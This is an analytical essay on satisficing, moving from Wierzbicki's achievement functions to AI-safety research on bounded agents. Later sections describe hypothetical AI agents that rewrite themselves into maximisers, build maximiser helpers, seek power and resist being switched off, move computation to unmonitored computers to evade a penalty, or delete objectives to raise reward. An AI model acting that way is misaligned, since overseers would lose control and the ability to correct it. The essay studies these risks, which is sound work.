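Wierzbicki had already proposed a different repair in *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (1980), which was republished in a journal in 1982. The paper describes a hypothetical organisation with a boss and a staff. The boss sets an aspiration level for every objective. The staff prepares one or more detailed plans, and the boss either accepts one or changes the levels and asks again.

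The boss and the staff agree on what the objectives are and on what counts as an improvement in each. They don't have to agree on how much of one objective is worth giving up for another. The staff proposes only undominated plans, and it takes the boss's levels seriously, which means something different in each of three situations:

- If the levels are out of reach, the staff comes as close to them as it can.
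- If they are just attainable, with nothing to spare, it proposes a plan that matches them exactly, even if it would have preferred another.
- If they are attainable with something to spare, it improves on them and decides for itself how to divide the surplus.

Goal programming does much the same in the first two situations, but not when the aspiration levels can be exceeded. In his 1998 paper, Wierzbicki joked that staff following Simon's model would then "stop working and start gossiping over drinks".

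### Achievement functions

Wierzbicki expressed the staff's preferences mathematically as what he called an achievement function. It scores an option by its surplus over each aspiration level, counting a shortfall as a negative surplus, and the staff picks the option with the highest score. The function has to meet two requirements.

Order preservation requires an option that is better on every objective to score higher. Ideally, an option that is better on some objectives and worse on none should score higher too. A weighted sum with positive weights meets both conditions.

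Order approximation requires that the options scoring higher than the aspiration levels be, almost exactly, those that improve on the levels. A weighted sum fails this requirement. With weights of 3 and 4, the levels (60, 70) score 460 and the option (40, 91) scores 484, although it falls 20 units short on the first objective. A staff that used this sum would be overriding the boss's wishes with its own idea of a good trade-off.

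One of Wierzbicki's examples of an achievement function is

s = min(ρ·min(dᵢ), Σdᵢ)

where dᵢ is the surplus on objective i and ρ is a constant. The staff multiplies the smallest surplus by ρ, adds up all the surpluses, and takes whichever result is lower. With two objectives and ρ = 2, the sum can never be less than twice the smaller surplus, so the score is simply twice the smaller surplus.

Take the levels (60, 70) again. Moving along the frontier raises one surplus and lowers the other, so the smaller surplus is as large as possible where the two are equal. Calling that common surplus t,

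(60 + t)² + (70 + t)² = 10,000

which gives t = 5.5. The staff therefore proposes (65.5, 75.5) and uses all 100 hours. The table shows the same calculation for other levels.

| Aspiration levels | Option chosen | Surplus on each objective | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (60, 70) | (65.5, 75.5) | 5.5 | 11.1 |
| (60, 80) | (60, 80) | 0 | 0 |
| (90, 50) | (87.8, 47.8) | −2.2 | −4.4 |
| (80, 80) | (70.7, 70.7) | −9.3 | −18.6 |

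The boss can tell from the sign of the best score whether the levels were attainable. If it is positive, the agent can exceed all of them. If it is negative, the agent can't meet them all, and if it is zero, the agent can meet them with nothing to spare. The boss can't tell this from the highest value of a weighted sum. For example, with weights of 3 and 4, the best available total is 500. Levels of (100, 20) total only 380, but they are out of reach because 100 units of x take every hour.

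The value of ρ affects how the staff divides a surplus. With ρ = 4, the levels (60, 70) lead to (68.5, 72.8). The sum of the surpluses is now lower than four times the smaller surplus whenever the larger surplus is less than three times the smaller. The staff therefore moves towards the even split, where the total is highest, until the surplus on x is three times the surplus on y. When the levels are out of reach, raising ρ from 2 to 4 makes no difference, because four times the worst shortfall is always the lower result. Wierzbicki was content to leave such details to the staff or a specialist, since the boss can always get a different plan by changing the levels.

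### What the staff can and cannot propose

Wierzbicki proved that the staff never proposes a plan if another is better on every objective. The better plan would have a larger surplus on each objective and therefore a higher score, so the staff would have chosen it instead.

This still allows a plan that is worse than another on some objectives and equal on the rest. Suppose the levels are (60, 70) and the only options are (65, 75) and (65, 90). With ρ = 2, both score 10, because the smaller surplus is 5 in each case, so the staff might propose the worse one. The usual fix is to score options by the smallest surplus plus a small fraction of the total surplus, say one percent. The scores are then 5.1 and 5.25, which breaks the tie in favour of (65, 90).

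With this fix, the function no longer matches the boss's levels exactly, which is why Wierzbicki required it only to approximate them. An option of (59.9, 90) now scores slightly above zero, although it misses the first level by a tenth of a unit. The staff will also never propose a plan if giving up one unit of one objective would gain more than 101 units of another. On the quarter circle, this rules out roughly the last unit at each end, including (100, 0). Wierzbicki considered this an advantage, because people don't usually mind a tiny loss on one objective if they gain a lot on another.

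He also proved that the boss can get any undominated plan, apart from extreme ones like these, just by changing the levels. If the boss sets the levels to match an undominated option, that option scores zero. No other option improves on it, so none scores higher, and it is therefore a best choice. This holds whatever the shape of the frontier, so it also covers options that no weighted sum selects. For example, if the options are (100, 0), (0, 100) and (45, 45), levels of (45, 45) select the third. Unattainable levels of (100, 100) also select it, because its worst shortfall is 55, compared with 100 for each of the others.

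*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) compares the weighted sum with the achievement function on a curve of possible designs with two costs, with the compromises in a dent in the curve. Across 99 settings of the weights, the weighted sum always gave one of the two extreme designs, while the achievement function could reach compromises between them. Frommann kept the aspiration levels at the ideal of zero cost and varied only the weights on the shortfalls, so changing these weights can steer the choice as well as moving the levels can.

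The boss can get a plan without being able to name it, because many different levels lead to the same plan. Barbati and Greco (2026) explain in *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression* that if the objectives have equal weights, raising or lowering every level by the same amount leaves the ranking of the options unchanged, both for the function with ρ = 2 and for the version with a fraction of the total. Levels of (50, 60) or (90, 100) therefore also lead to (65.5, 75.5). The boss can be far too modest or far too ambitious and still get that plan, as long as the second level is 10 units above the first.

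### Revising the levels

Wierzbicki expected the boss to learn from the staff's proposals. In his procedure, the boss first learns the most that is attainable on each objective separately, then states aspiration levels. The staff responds with a main proposal and one alternative for each objective. It finds each alternative by raising only that objective's level, by the distance between the boss's levels and the main proposal.

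If the boss asks for (80, 80), the main proposal is (70.7, 70.7), about 13.1 units away. Raising the first level by that distance, to 93.1, gives (77, 63.8), and raising the second instead gives (63.8, 77). The boss can accept one of the three or state new levels. Levels far out of reach produce widely spread alternatives and nearly attainable levels produce similar ones, so the boss sees the frontier roughly at first and in more detail later.

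In *ParetoChat*, Ceyhan (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns a request in ordinary language, such as one for a cheaper plan, into weights, priorities or aspiration levels and passes them to a conventional optimisation program. Ceyhan applied it to assigning orders to couriers at the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. The model sometimes misinterpreted what the user wanted, so Ceyhan recommends showing users the numbers it has chosen so they can correct them.

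Managers don't always consider such methods. In *Bounded rationality and multicriteria decision aiding*, Kaliszewski (2025) recalls advising a bank that was buying risk-measurement software. The bank spent eleven months preparing and comparing three bids on cost and technical quality, and no bid dominated another. The board then spent four hours on a presentation in which an arrow moved from bid to bid as the weights changed. Kaliszewski had wanted to use a function closely related to Wierzbicki's, but the bank dismissed the idea before he could present it. He concludes that tools for this stage must be quick and easy to understand, because by then the people in charge have little time left.

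### Whether this is still satisficing

Wierzbicki named this behaviour "quasi-satisficing" in 1983, and Ogryczak used the name to contrast it with goal programming, which he regarded as strict satisficing. He showed that the two can use almost the same formula. Goal programming never gives a surplus a negative weight, so a surplus either adds to the total deviation or leaves it unchanged. When Ogryczak made the weight negative, so that a surplus reduced the total, the computer returned an undominated option for all eight of his pairs of targets. In *Preemptive Reference Point Method* (1997), he wrote that in goal programming no outcome is better than meeting the levels exactly, whereas a quasi-satisficer prefers meeting them exactly to every outcome except those that dominate it.

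A quasi-satisficer never refuses an improvement it can get without giving anything up, so it would take the higher of two firm offers for a house, as an ordinary satisficer does. But an ordinary satisficer stops searching once it has a satisfactory offer, while Wierzbicki's staff goes on to find out whether any other plan would be better. By that test, the staff is a maximiser whose aggregate objective is the achievement function.

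The aspiration levels may not work as a standard of "enough" when the staff chooses a plan. With ρ = 2, raising every level by 40 units changes the sign of the score but not the plan, so the levels set a direction rather than a threshold. With ρ = 4, they do act as a threshold, because the staff aims for a larger total only once it has met every level. Ogryczak noticed a related oddity in the version that adds a small fraction of the total. That version can rank an option that misses two levels by one unit each and beats a third by ten above an option that misses only one level by one unit and meets the others exactly. A satisficer would presumably choose the second option, which misses fewer levels. In his 1997 version, the computer therefore minimises the shortfalls before it considers any surplus.

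The boss can still be a satisficer. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki (1988), in *Aspiration Based Decision Analysis and Support Part I*, define a quasi-satisficing decision maker as someone who maximises when outcomes fall below the aspiration levels, but who can choose whether to go on maximising once the levels are attainable. Such a person might stop there to cooperate with others. Wierzbicki also observed that people using his method tend to accept a satisfactory trade-off between the objectives quite soon, without looking for the best point on the frontier. The staff still makes sure the plan they accept wastes nothing.

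Simon might object that a real staff has no time to find undominated plans. Wierzbicki replied that we can judge the staff by what is possible in the time it has, and that its task is simpler than working out what would be best for the whole organisation. This reply is stronger for a computer choosing among plans that a model already describes than for a person who has to find the plans first.

Lewandowski and Wierzbicki go further, arguing that someone who is certain of having listed every relevant outcome has no rational reason to be satisfied with a dominated option. If Slote is right that his office worker can rationally turn down a snack he would enjoy, that is a counterexample. For most decisions, though, being certain that the list is complete is the harder condition to meet.

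The 15 unused hours in the hours example are wasted only if the agent has no other use for them. Wierzbicki suggested treating resources such as time and money as objectives too. If the agent also values free time, it can set aspiration levels of 60 units, 70 units and 15 free hours. The plan from goal programming is then undominated and scores exactly zero on the achievement function.

If nobody lists free time, the staff will use it all to gain 5.5 units of each objective, whereas goal programming would have left it alone. Stopping at the targets can therefore protect things the planner forgot to mention, but only by luck, since nothing in the method favours the plan that spares them. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) describe an algorithm for artificial agents that is meant to depend less on luck. It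 meets several aspirations on average without maximising anything, and uses the remaining freedom to choose actions by separate safety criteria.

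## Whether an artificial agent can be a stable satisficer

An artificial agent that satisfices may stop doing so if it can rewrite its own program or build other agents. Ordinary software can do neither, and programmers often write it to satisfice without being asked. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) describes a 2009 study in which Rosenfeld and Kraus analysed 98 programs by computer science students, 41 for a shopping problem and 57 for a problem about a monopoly. The students' grades depended on how well the programs performed, and they could use as much computing power as they liked, yet none of them programmed the exact optimum. About three quarters of the programs dealt with certain variables first, stopped once a value was satisfactory, and lowered goals that turned out to be unrealistic. Some of the shopping programs used a rough price limit,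 such as 800 instead of the optimal 789.20.

Those programs will remain satisficers because they cannot change their own rule. A more capable agent might be able to, and it might find that changing the rule is a good enough way to reach its goal.

### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, that this would often happen. His satisficer has a utility function U that counts paperclips, and it is content once it expects 9 of them, for instance when it is 90 percent sure of having made ten. He reasoned as follows:

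1. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one.
2. The expected value of U is therefore at least as high with a maximiser in charge as with an otherwise identical satisficer.
3. If the satisficer has a plan that would reach its target, it would also reach the target by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the plan to that.
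4. If the plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting itself is the easier way.

Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their programmers rule out every version of this trick. The title of his post slightly overstates his argument, because the four steps show that becoming a maximiser is good enough for the agent, not that the agent prefers it to every other option that is good enough.

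A commenter found a case where a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, the satisficer on the game show, wants 9 paperclips, but this time the show begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9 and, if she refuses those, 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her target. If she became a maximiser before the toss, she would refuse the 9 and take the 10, so she could expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

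If she could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it, she could plan to refuse the 9 and wouldn't need to rewrite herself. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser. That is true on the game show, where only one strategy reaches the target. If several strategies reached it, she could choose any of them.

### Costs, risks and several targets

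The second step assumes that maximising has no drawbacks of its own. A maximiser may spend longer searching, so an agent that maximises p − c, paperclips minus the cost of the optimisation, could do worse by becoming a maximiser of p alone. Armstrong made an exception for worlds in which other agents punish maximisers. A commenter added that a satisficer might make modest requests instead of trying to take over the world, because the attempt would arouse opposition. But a competent maximiser would also account for that opposition, so this is a better argument against a reckless plan than against becoming a maximiser.

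Other commenters thought that satisficers would be more cautious than maximisers. This depends on whether the threshold applies to the expected number of paperclips or to the number actually made. Armstrong's agent only needs the expected number to be at least 9, so it would be satisfied with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, an average of 10. An agent that valued each paperclip up to the ninth and none after that would find this gamble almost worthless, and would have a good reason not to put a paperclip maximiser in charge.

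Armstrong replied that the second agent is already a maximiser, with a cap on its utility. The cap doesn't limit how hard it optimises. When it is 99 percent sure that it has its 9 paperclips, its expected utility is 8.91. Counting them again until it is 99.9 percent sure raises that to 8.99. It has a reason to keep checking as long as any doubt remains, unless checking lowers its expected utility in some other way or its designers limit its time and resources.

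Having several targets seems to offer more protection. In the hours example, an agent that needs 55 units of each objective can't reach its targets by becoming a maximiser of x, which would end up at (100, 0). When a commenter made this point, Armstrong answered that the targets can be combined. If N₁ and N₂ are the required levels of two utilities U₁ and U₂, the agent can define

U₃ = min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂)

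and require the expected value of U₃ to be above zero. It could then turn itself into a maximiser of U₃, which is the same as Wierzbicki's smallest surplus. In the hours example, that maximiser would choose the even split.

The combined target is stricter than the two separate ones. If an agent needs an average of 45 units of each, a coin flip between (100, 0) and (0, 100) meets both separate targets, because it gives an expected 50 of each. But U₃ is −45 whichever way the coin lands. Armstrong's general point still holds, since the agent could use the minimum of the two expected surpluses instead.

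The commenter replied that a maximiser of U₃ would at least find it hard to ruin things it doesn't count, because the more things it counts, the more likely it is that some of them depend on things it doesn't. This may well be true when the goods complement each other. But when they compete for the same resources, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent has a reason to use up whatever it doesn't count.

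Forbidding the agent to rewrite itself would not be enough to keep it mild. Commenters pointed out that it could build a maximiser as a helper, and that the helper might carry on after the satisficer was satisfied. Armstrong agreed that a rule against becoming or releasing "a maximiser or something similar" would be very tricky to program.

### What a satisficer does once several options are good enough

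Armstrong came back to the subject in March and April 2015, with four posts that appear in *Satisficer*, LessWrong's list of posts on the topic. By then he thought the real problem was that nobody had defined what satisficers do, rather than that they want to become maximisers.

He imagined an agent that needs an expected utility of only 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent could also meet this target by turning itself into a paperclip maximiser, which would press the button too, or into a maximiser of almost anything else that leads it to press the button along the way. Or it could send out another agent to convert the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. The target allows all of these, so if we want the agent to do no more than necessary, we have to add that requirement.

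This objection is stronger than the one from 2011 because it doesn't depend on maximising being especially useful. It is also less alarming, because a satisficer in Simon's sense takes the first satisfactory option it finds, and in this example it would probably think of pressing the button long before it thought of cream cheese. Rewriting itself becomes a serious possibility when the task is so hard that the agent finds no simpler solution first, and unfortunately those are the tasks for which people would most want a very capable agent.

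### The retargetability theorem

One way to define a satisficer's behaviour is to have it choose at random. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider a satisficer that is equally likely to pick any outcome whose expected utility reaches its threshold. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, the player's character either runs into a ghost and dies, or survives and reaches a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. The table shows how likely the character is to survive under each if the satisficer's threshold is 3.

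| Utility of ghost, cherry, apple | Maximiser survives | Satisficer survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0% | 50% |
| 5, 10, 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 5, 0, 10 | 100% | 50% |
| 0, 10, 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0, 5, 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 67% | 67% |

The averages are the same because both agents choose based only on the utilities. Across all six assignments, each outcome receives each utility equally often, so each agent picks each outcome a third of the time. Two of the three outcomes require the character to stay alive, so both agents survive two thirds of the time on average. If 99 out of 100 outcomes required survival, both would survive 99 percent of the time on average.

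Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable from death to survival if, whenever it favours death, rearranging the utilities can make it favour survival. The maximiser is retargetable in two ways, because when the ghost has the highest utility, swapping that utility with either the cherry's or the apple's makes the maximiser favour survival. Their main theorem generalises this to any two sets of outcomes. If every assignment of utilities that makes a rule favour the first set can be rearranged in n ways to make it favour the second, and all the resulting assignments are different, then at least n times as many assignments favour the second set as the first. In the table, the maximiser favours survival four times and death twice. The satisficer favours survival twice and death never, and is indifferent in the other four cases.

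The theorem covers many other rules, including one that picks the outcome with the lowest utility. It doesn't cover an agent that always runs into the ghost, since no change to the utilities affects what that agent does. Turner and Tadepalli use "power" to mean the ability to reach many different outcomes, so by their definition the character seeks power by staying alive.

This undermines the idea that an agent is safe just because it settles for enough. But the theorem is a count of possible utility functions, and designers don't choose those at random. If designers want an agent to accept being switched off, they can give that outcome the highest utility. A maximiser would then always accept it, while the satisficer in the table would accept it only half the time.

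The theorem also implies little about trained systems without further assumptions. Applying it to them requires showing that changing the reward in training changes which outcomes the trained system brings about. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never got out of the first room, so changing the reward could not make it go anywhere else. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms is retargetable, because whether it leaves the first room depends on whether a sword or a key is worth more. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power, but they describe this as speculation. Their prediction depends, among other things, on different rewards giving the agent different goals, and they note that a system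 trained on a reward doesn't necessarily pursue that reward.

In 2022 they thought that the agents of the time posed no such danger, because those agents could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist being switched off. This reasoning relied on the agents' limited abilities rather than their tendencies, so it becomes less reassuring as abilities improve.

### Mild search when thinking has a cost

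If a satisficer may become a maximiser, perhaps designers should start with a maximiser that has a reason to stop early. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* considers agents whose thinking is part of the world they act on, for example because it takes place on a chip that uses electricity. A designer can make such an agent's utility function penalise the resources its thinking uses.

The post compares the agent to someone who pays for tickets with random numbers on them and can cash in only the highest. This is the same problem as searching for one good offer, except that the agent searches for a plan and uses computing time to do so. The agent therefore accepts the first plan above its reservation level and doesn't search for an extreme one. Some neural networks already work a little like this. In a design by Alex Graves, the network controls how long it computes, and training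 penalises it for taking longer.

A high penalty on thinking might also make the penalty harder to evade, because an agent that considers fewer plans is less likely to find a way around it. A capable agent would look for such ways, such as moving its thinking to another computer where nobody counts it. If one plan in a thousand does this, an agent that considers ten plans has a 1 percent chance of finding one, while an agent that considers a thousand has a 63 percent chance.

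But the restraint disappears once the agent has avoided the penalty, because it can then search indefinitely. If it has a 1 percent chance of escaping the penalty at each step, the chance that it has escaped is 63 percent after 100 steps and 95 percent after 300. The change could also be sudden, because an agent that avoids part of the penalty can search longer, which makes it more likely to find a way of avoiding the rest.

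Even a penalty that the agent can't avoid may be hard to set. It would probably penalize carrying out plans as well as choosing them, so the agent would prefer simple plans to good ones. If the task is hard enough, the agent's best choice may be to give up immediately and switch itself off. The post's author doesn't expect a straightforward version to work but thinks the idea deserves more research. It seems most promising for short tasks, where the agent has few chances to escape.

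### Agents that aim at a target

Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators take a different approach. Their agents aim for a particular average result, not for at least a certain amount. When there is only one variable, the method of Dima and colleagues works roughly like this:

1. For each action, the agent calculates the lowest and highest average totals it could still achieve after taking it.
2. It picks any action it likes and aims as close to the target as that action allows.
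3. If this would put it above or below the target, it picks a second action that errs in the other direction. It then draws lots between the two, with probabilities that make the average come out right.
4. After acting, it sets a new target at the same relative position within the range now open to it, and starts again.

Heitzig and his collaborators illustrate this with an agent that buys apples. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which has a two-in-three chance of getting there before closing time. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. Its expected number of apples is therefore 0 if it stays at home, between 3 and 6 if it walks, and between 2 and 4 if it takes public transport.

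Suppose the agent's target is an average of 2.5 apples. If it picks walking, the closest it can get is 3, so it sometimes stays at home instead. It walks and buys one pack with a probability of 5/6, which gives an average of 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. If it picks public transport, its target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. On reaching the market, it therefore aims for 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, by buying a second pack with a probability of 1/4. It reaches the market two times out of three, so its average is again 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

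The agent can choose between these methods by other criteria, such as predictability. Walking is more predictable, with a standard deviation of 1.1 apples, compared with 2.1 for public transport. A cruder agent could reach the same average by choosing at random between getting as many apples as possible and getting none. Heitzig and his collaborators warn that this would be catastrophic in other settings. An agent that had to restore the Earth's temperature to its pre-industrial level could do so on average by choosing at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

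A target makes Armstrong's trick less useful. If the apple buyer turned itself into an apple maximiser, it would come home with 6 apples and miss its target. Dima and colleagues also note that even an agent that starts out as a satisficer with a target of "at least this much" may avoid maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would. This is because its range of acceptable results can shrink as it goes along and may no longer include the maximum.

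The objection from 2015 still applies, though. An agent could buy an average of 2.5 apples and also convert the universe into cream cheese, because the target rules out too many apples but not other side effects.

### Several targets at once

Dima and colleagues extend the method to several variables. The user describes a set of acceptable averages, such as ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than €1 each. The set must be convex, meaning that any point between two acceptable points is also acceptable. Because the set can contain trade-offs, the agent never has to combine the variables into one number.

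For two variables, the agent needs three reference policies whose average results form a triangle around the point it aims for. In the hours example, if that point is (60, 60), the three policies can be doing nothing, choosing (60, 80) and choosing (80, 60). If the agent does nothing with probability 1/7 and chooses each of the others with probability 3/7, it gets 60 of each on average. In a longer task, it picks an action freely at each step and uses the reference policies to find other actions that balance that action. It gives the freely chosen action the highest probability that keeps the average within the set. In general, the agent needs one more reference policy than there are variables.

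The agent uses its freedom to apply separate safety criteria, such as avoiding situations from which it could make the world very unpredictable, whether through a fault or on purpose, and acting much as people usually do in similar tasks. Dima and colleagues advise against fully optimising even these criteria, and prefer that the agent choose partly at random, with safer actions more likely. They argue that a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. That seems right for individual actions, but Turner and Tadepalli's theorem gives some reason for caution about outcomes. If most acceptable outcomes require the agent to keep running, an agent that picks one at random will usually keep running.

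The guarantee covers only averages, so it is of little use to someone who needs both food and water every day. It also assumes that the agent's model of the world is correct and that the task is finite and never returns to an earlier state. Within those limits, the calculation is manageable because the preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, and the time per step grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

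### Combining objectives so that losses count more

Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert propose agents that still maximise, but with a different function to maximise. Each agent has several objectives, such as doing a job and leaving everything else undisturbed. It applies a concave function to its result on each objective before combining the results, so that larger gains bring diminishing returns while larger losses count exponentially more.

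A simple function of this kind scores a gain of g as ln(1 + g) and a loss of L as 1 − e^L. Suppose an action brings a gain on one objective and a loss on another, and the agent adds the two scores. The table shows the largest loss the agent would accept before preferring to do nothing.

| Gain on one objective | Largest acceptable loss on the other |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 2.07 |
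| 1,000,000 | 2.70 |

An agent that added up gains and losses would accept a loss of a million for a gain of a million, while one that insisted on no loss at all would refuse to lose even a hundredth of a unit. The concave function gives something in between. Smith and colleagues presented this approach at a 2021 workshop, using a standard toy problem called BreakableBottles. Their agent solved it faster than one that had to reach a threshold on the safety objective before trying to do well at the task. One toy problem is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the table, since an agent that can accept tiny losses has more ways to get something done.

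With many objectives, however, such an agent may never act. The agent in the table needs a gain of about 4.6 to accept a loss of 1 on a single objective, 172 to accept that loss on each of three objectives, and about 29 million to accept it on each of ten. Smith and colleagues suggest that this paralysis might be useful as a signal that the agent should ask a human. The units matter just as much, because measuring the harm in units a tenth of the size would turn a loss of 1 into a loss of 10, and hardly any gain would make up for that.

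A commenter asked whether this was just ordinary maximisation with a more complicated objective. It is for an agent that transforms its scores and adds them. Such an agent is a maximiser from the start, so Armstrong's argument isn't a problem for it. The commenter still saw value in keeping the objectives separate, because people can inspect each score and can change how the scores are combined while the agent is running.

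Smith and colleagues worry about a different kind of instability. An agent whose objectives conflict badly might be able to raise its total reward by deleting one of them. Whether it would depends on how it judges the change. If it predicts the consequences and scores them by its present objectives, the deletion will usually look bad because it would lead the agent to neglect one of those objectives. If it considers only how high its future reward will be, deleting the objective that keeps lowering the total looks like an easy improvement.

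### Thresholds in language models

Most of this work concerns agents with an explicit utility function or world model. Language models have neither in any obvious form, but developers can impose a threshold on them from outside. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, a method that maximises one quality of a response, such as helpfulness, while keeping others above set levels.

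A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, SITAlign takes ten candidate tokens and estimates how helpful and how harmless the finished response would be if the model chose each one. It then raises the probability of the tokens that score well. The weight on harmlessness is a Lagrange multiplier, like the one for the 60-unit requirement in the hours example. The model doesn't need to be retrained, and a user can change the threshold from one task to the next.

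To find a threshold, the researchers divided responses into six bands by harmlessness score, which ranged from −36 to 0, and asked another model, GPT-4, to judge 20 responses from each band. GPT-4 rated more than 90 percent of the responses scoring −12 or higher as harmless. The researchers conclude that there is little point in raising a response's score above −12.

SITAlign was compared with a method that maximises a weighted sum, on three pairs of qualities. The threshold was a 50 percent "win-tie rate", meaning GPT-4 judged the response at least as good as the original model's half the time. With the threshold on harmlessness, SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was higher by 22.3 percent. With the threshold on humour, it was higher by about 10 percent.

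The weighted sum did better on harmlessness and humour because it kept optimising for both. The experiment therefore shows that the two methods pick different points on the trade-off, not that one dominates the other. Which point is better depends on the stakes. A threshold makes sense for humour, but if up to a tenth of the responses that pass a harmlessness threshold are harmful, a developer might have good reason to aim higher.

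SITAlign is also not a satisficer in Simon's sense, since it maximises helpfulness subject to constraints. It is stable for the same reason as the students' programs. The threshold is part of a separate procedure that selects the tokens, and the model cannot change it.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested how language models behave without such a procedure, to see whether the old worry about runaway maximisers still applied to these models. In their tests, a model receives short text reports over many steps. Its task may be to keep a variable near a fixed level, as an animal does with its body temperature, to use a resource without exhausting it, or to balance several objectives with diminishing returns.

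The models could generally keep a single variable near its target level, but had more trouble using a resource sustainably. In the long runs, some at first balanced their objectives, then switched to increasing one without limit, and usually did not recover. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models only appear to have several limited objectives, and that underneath they still tend towards maximising a single one.

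If so, an agent can stop being a satisficer without deciding to rewrite itself. But a model that keeps increasing one variable may just be repeating its earlier steps, which it can read in its own record, rather than maximising. An experimenter could test this by swapping the rewards for two variables halfway through. A maximiser would switch to the other variable, while a model that was only repeating itself would keep increasing the same one.
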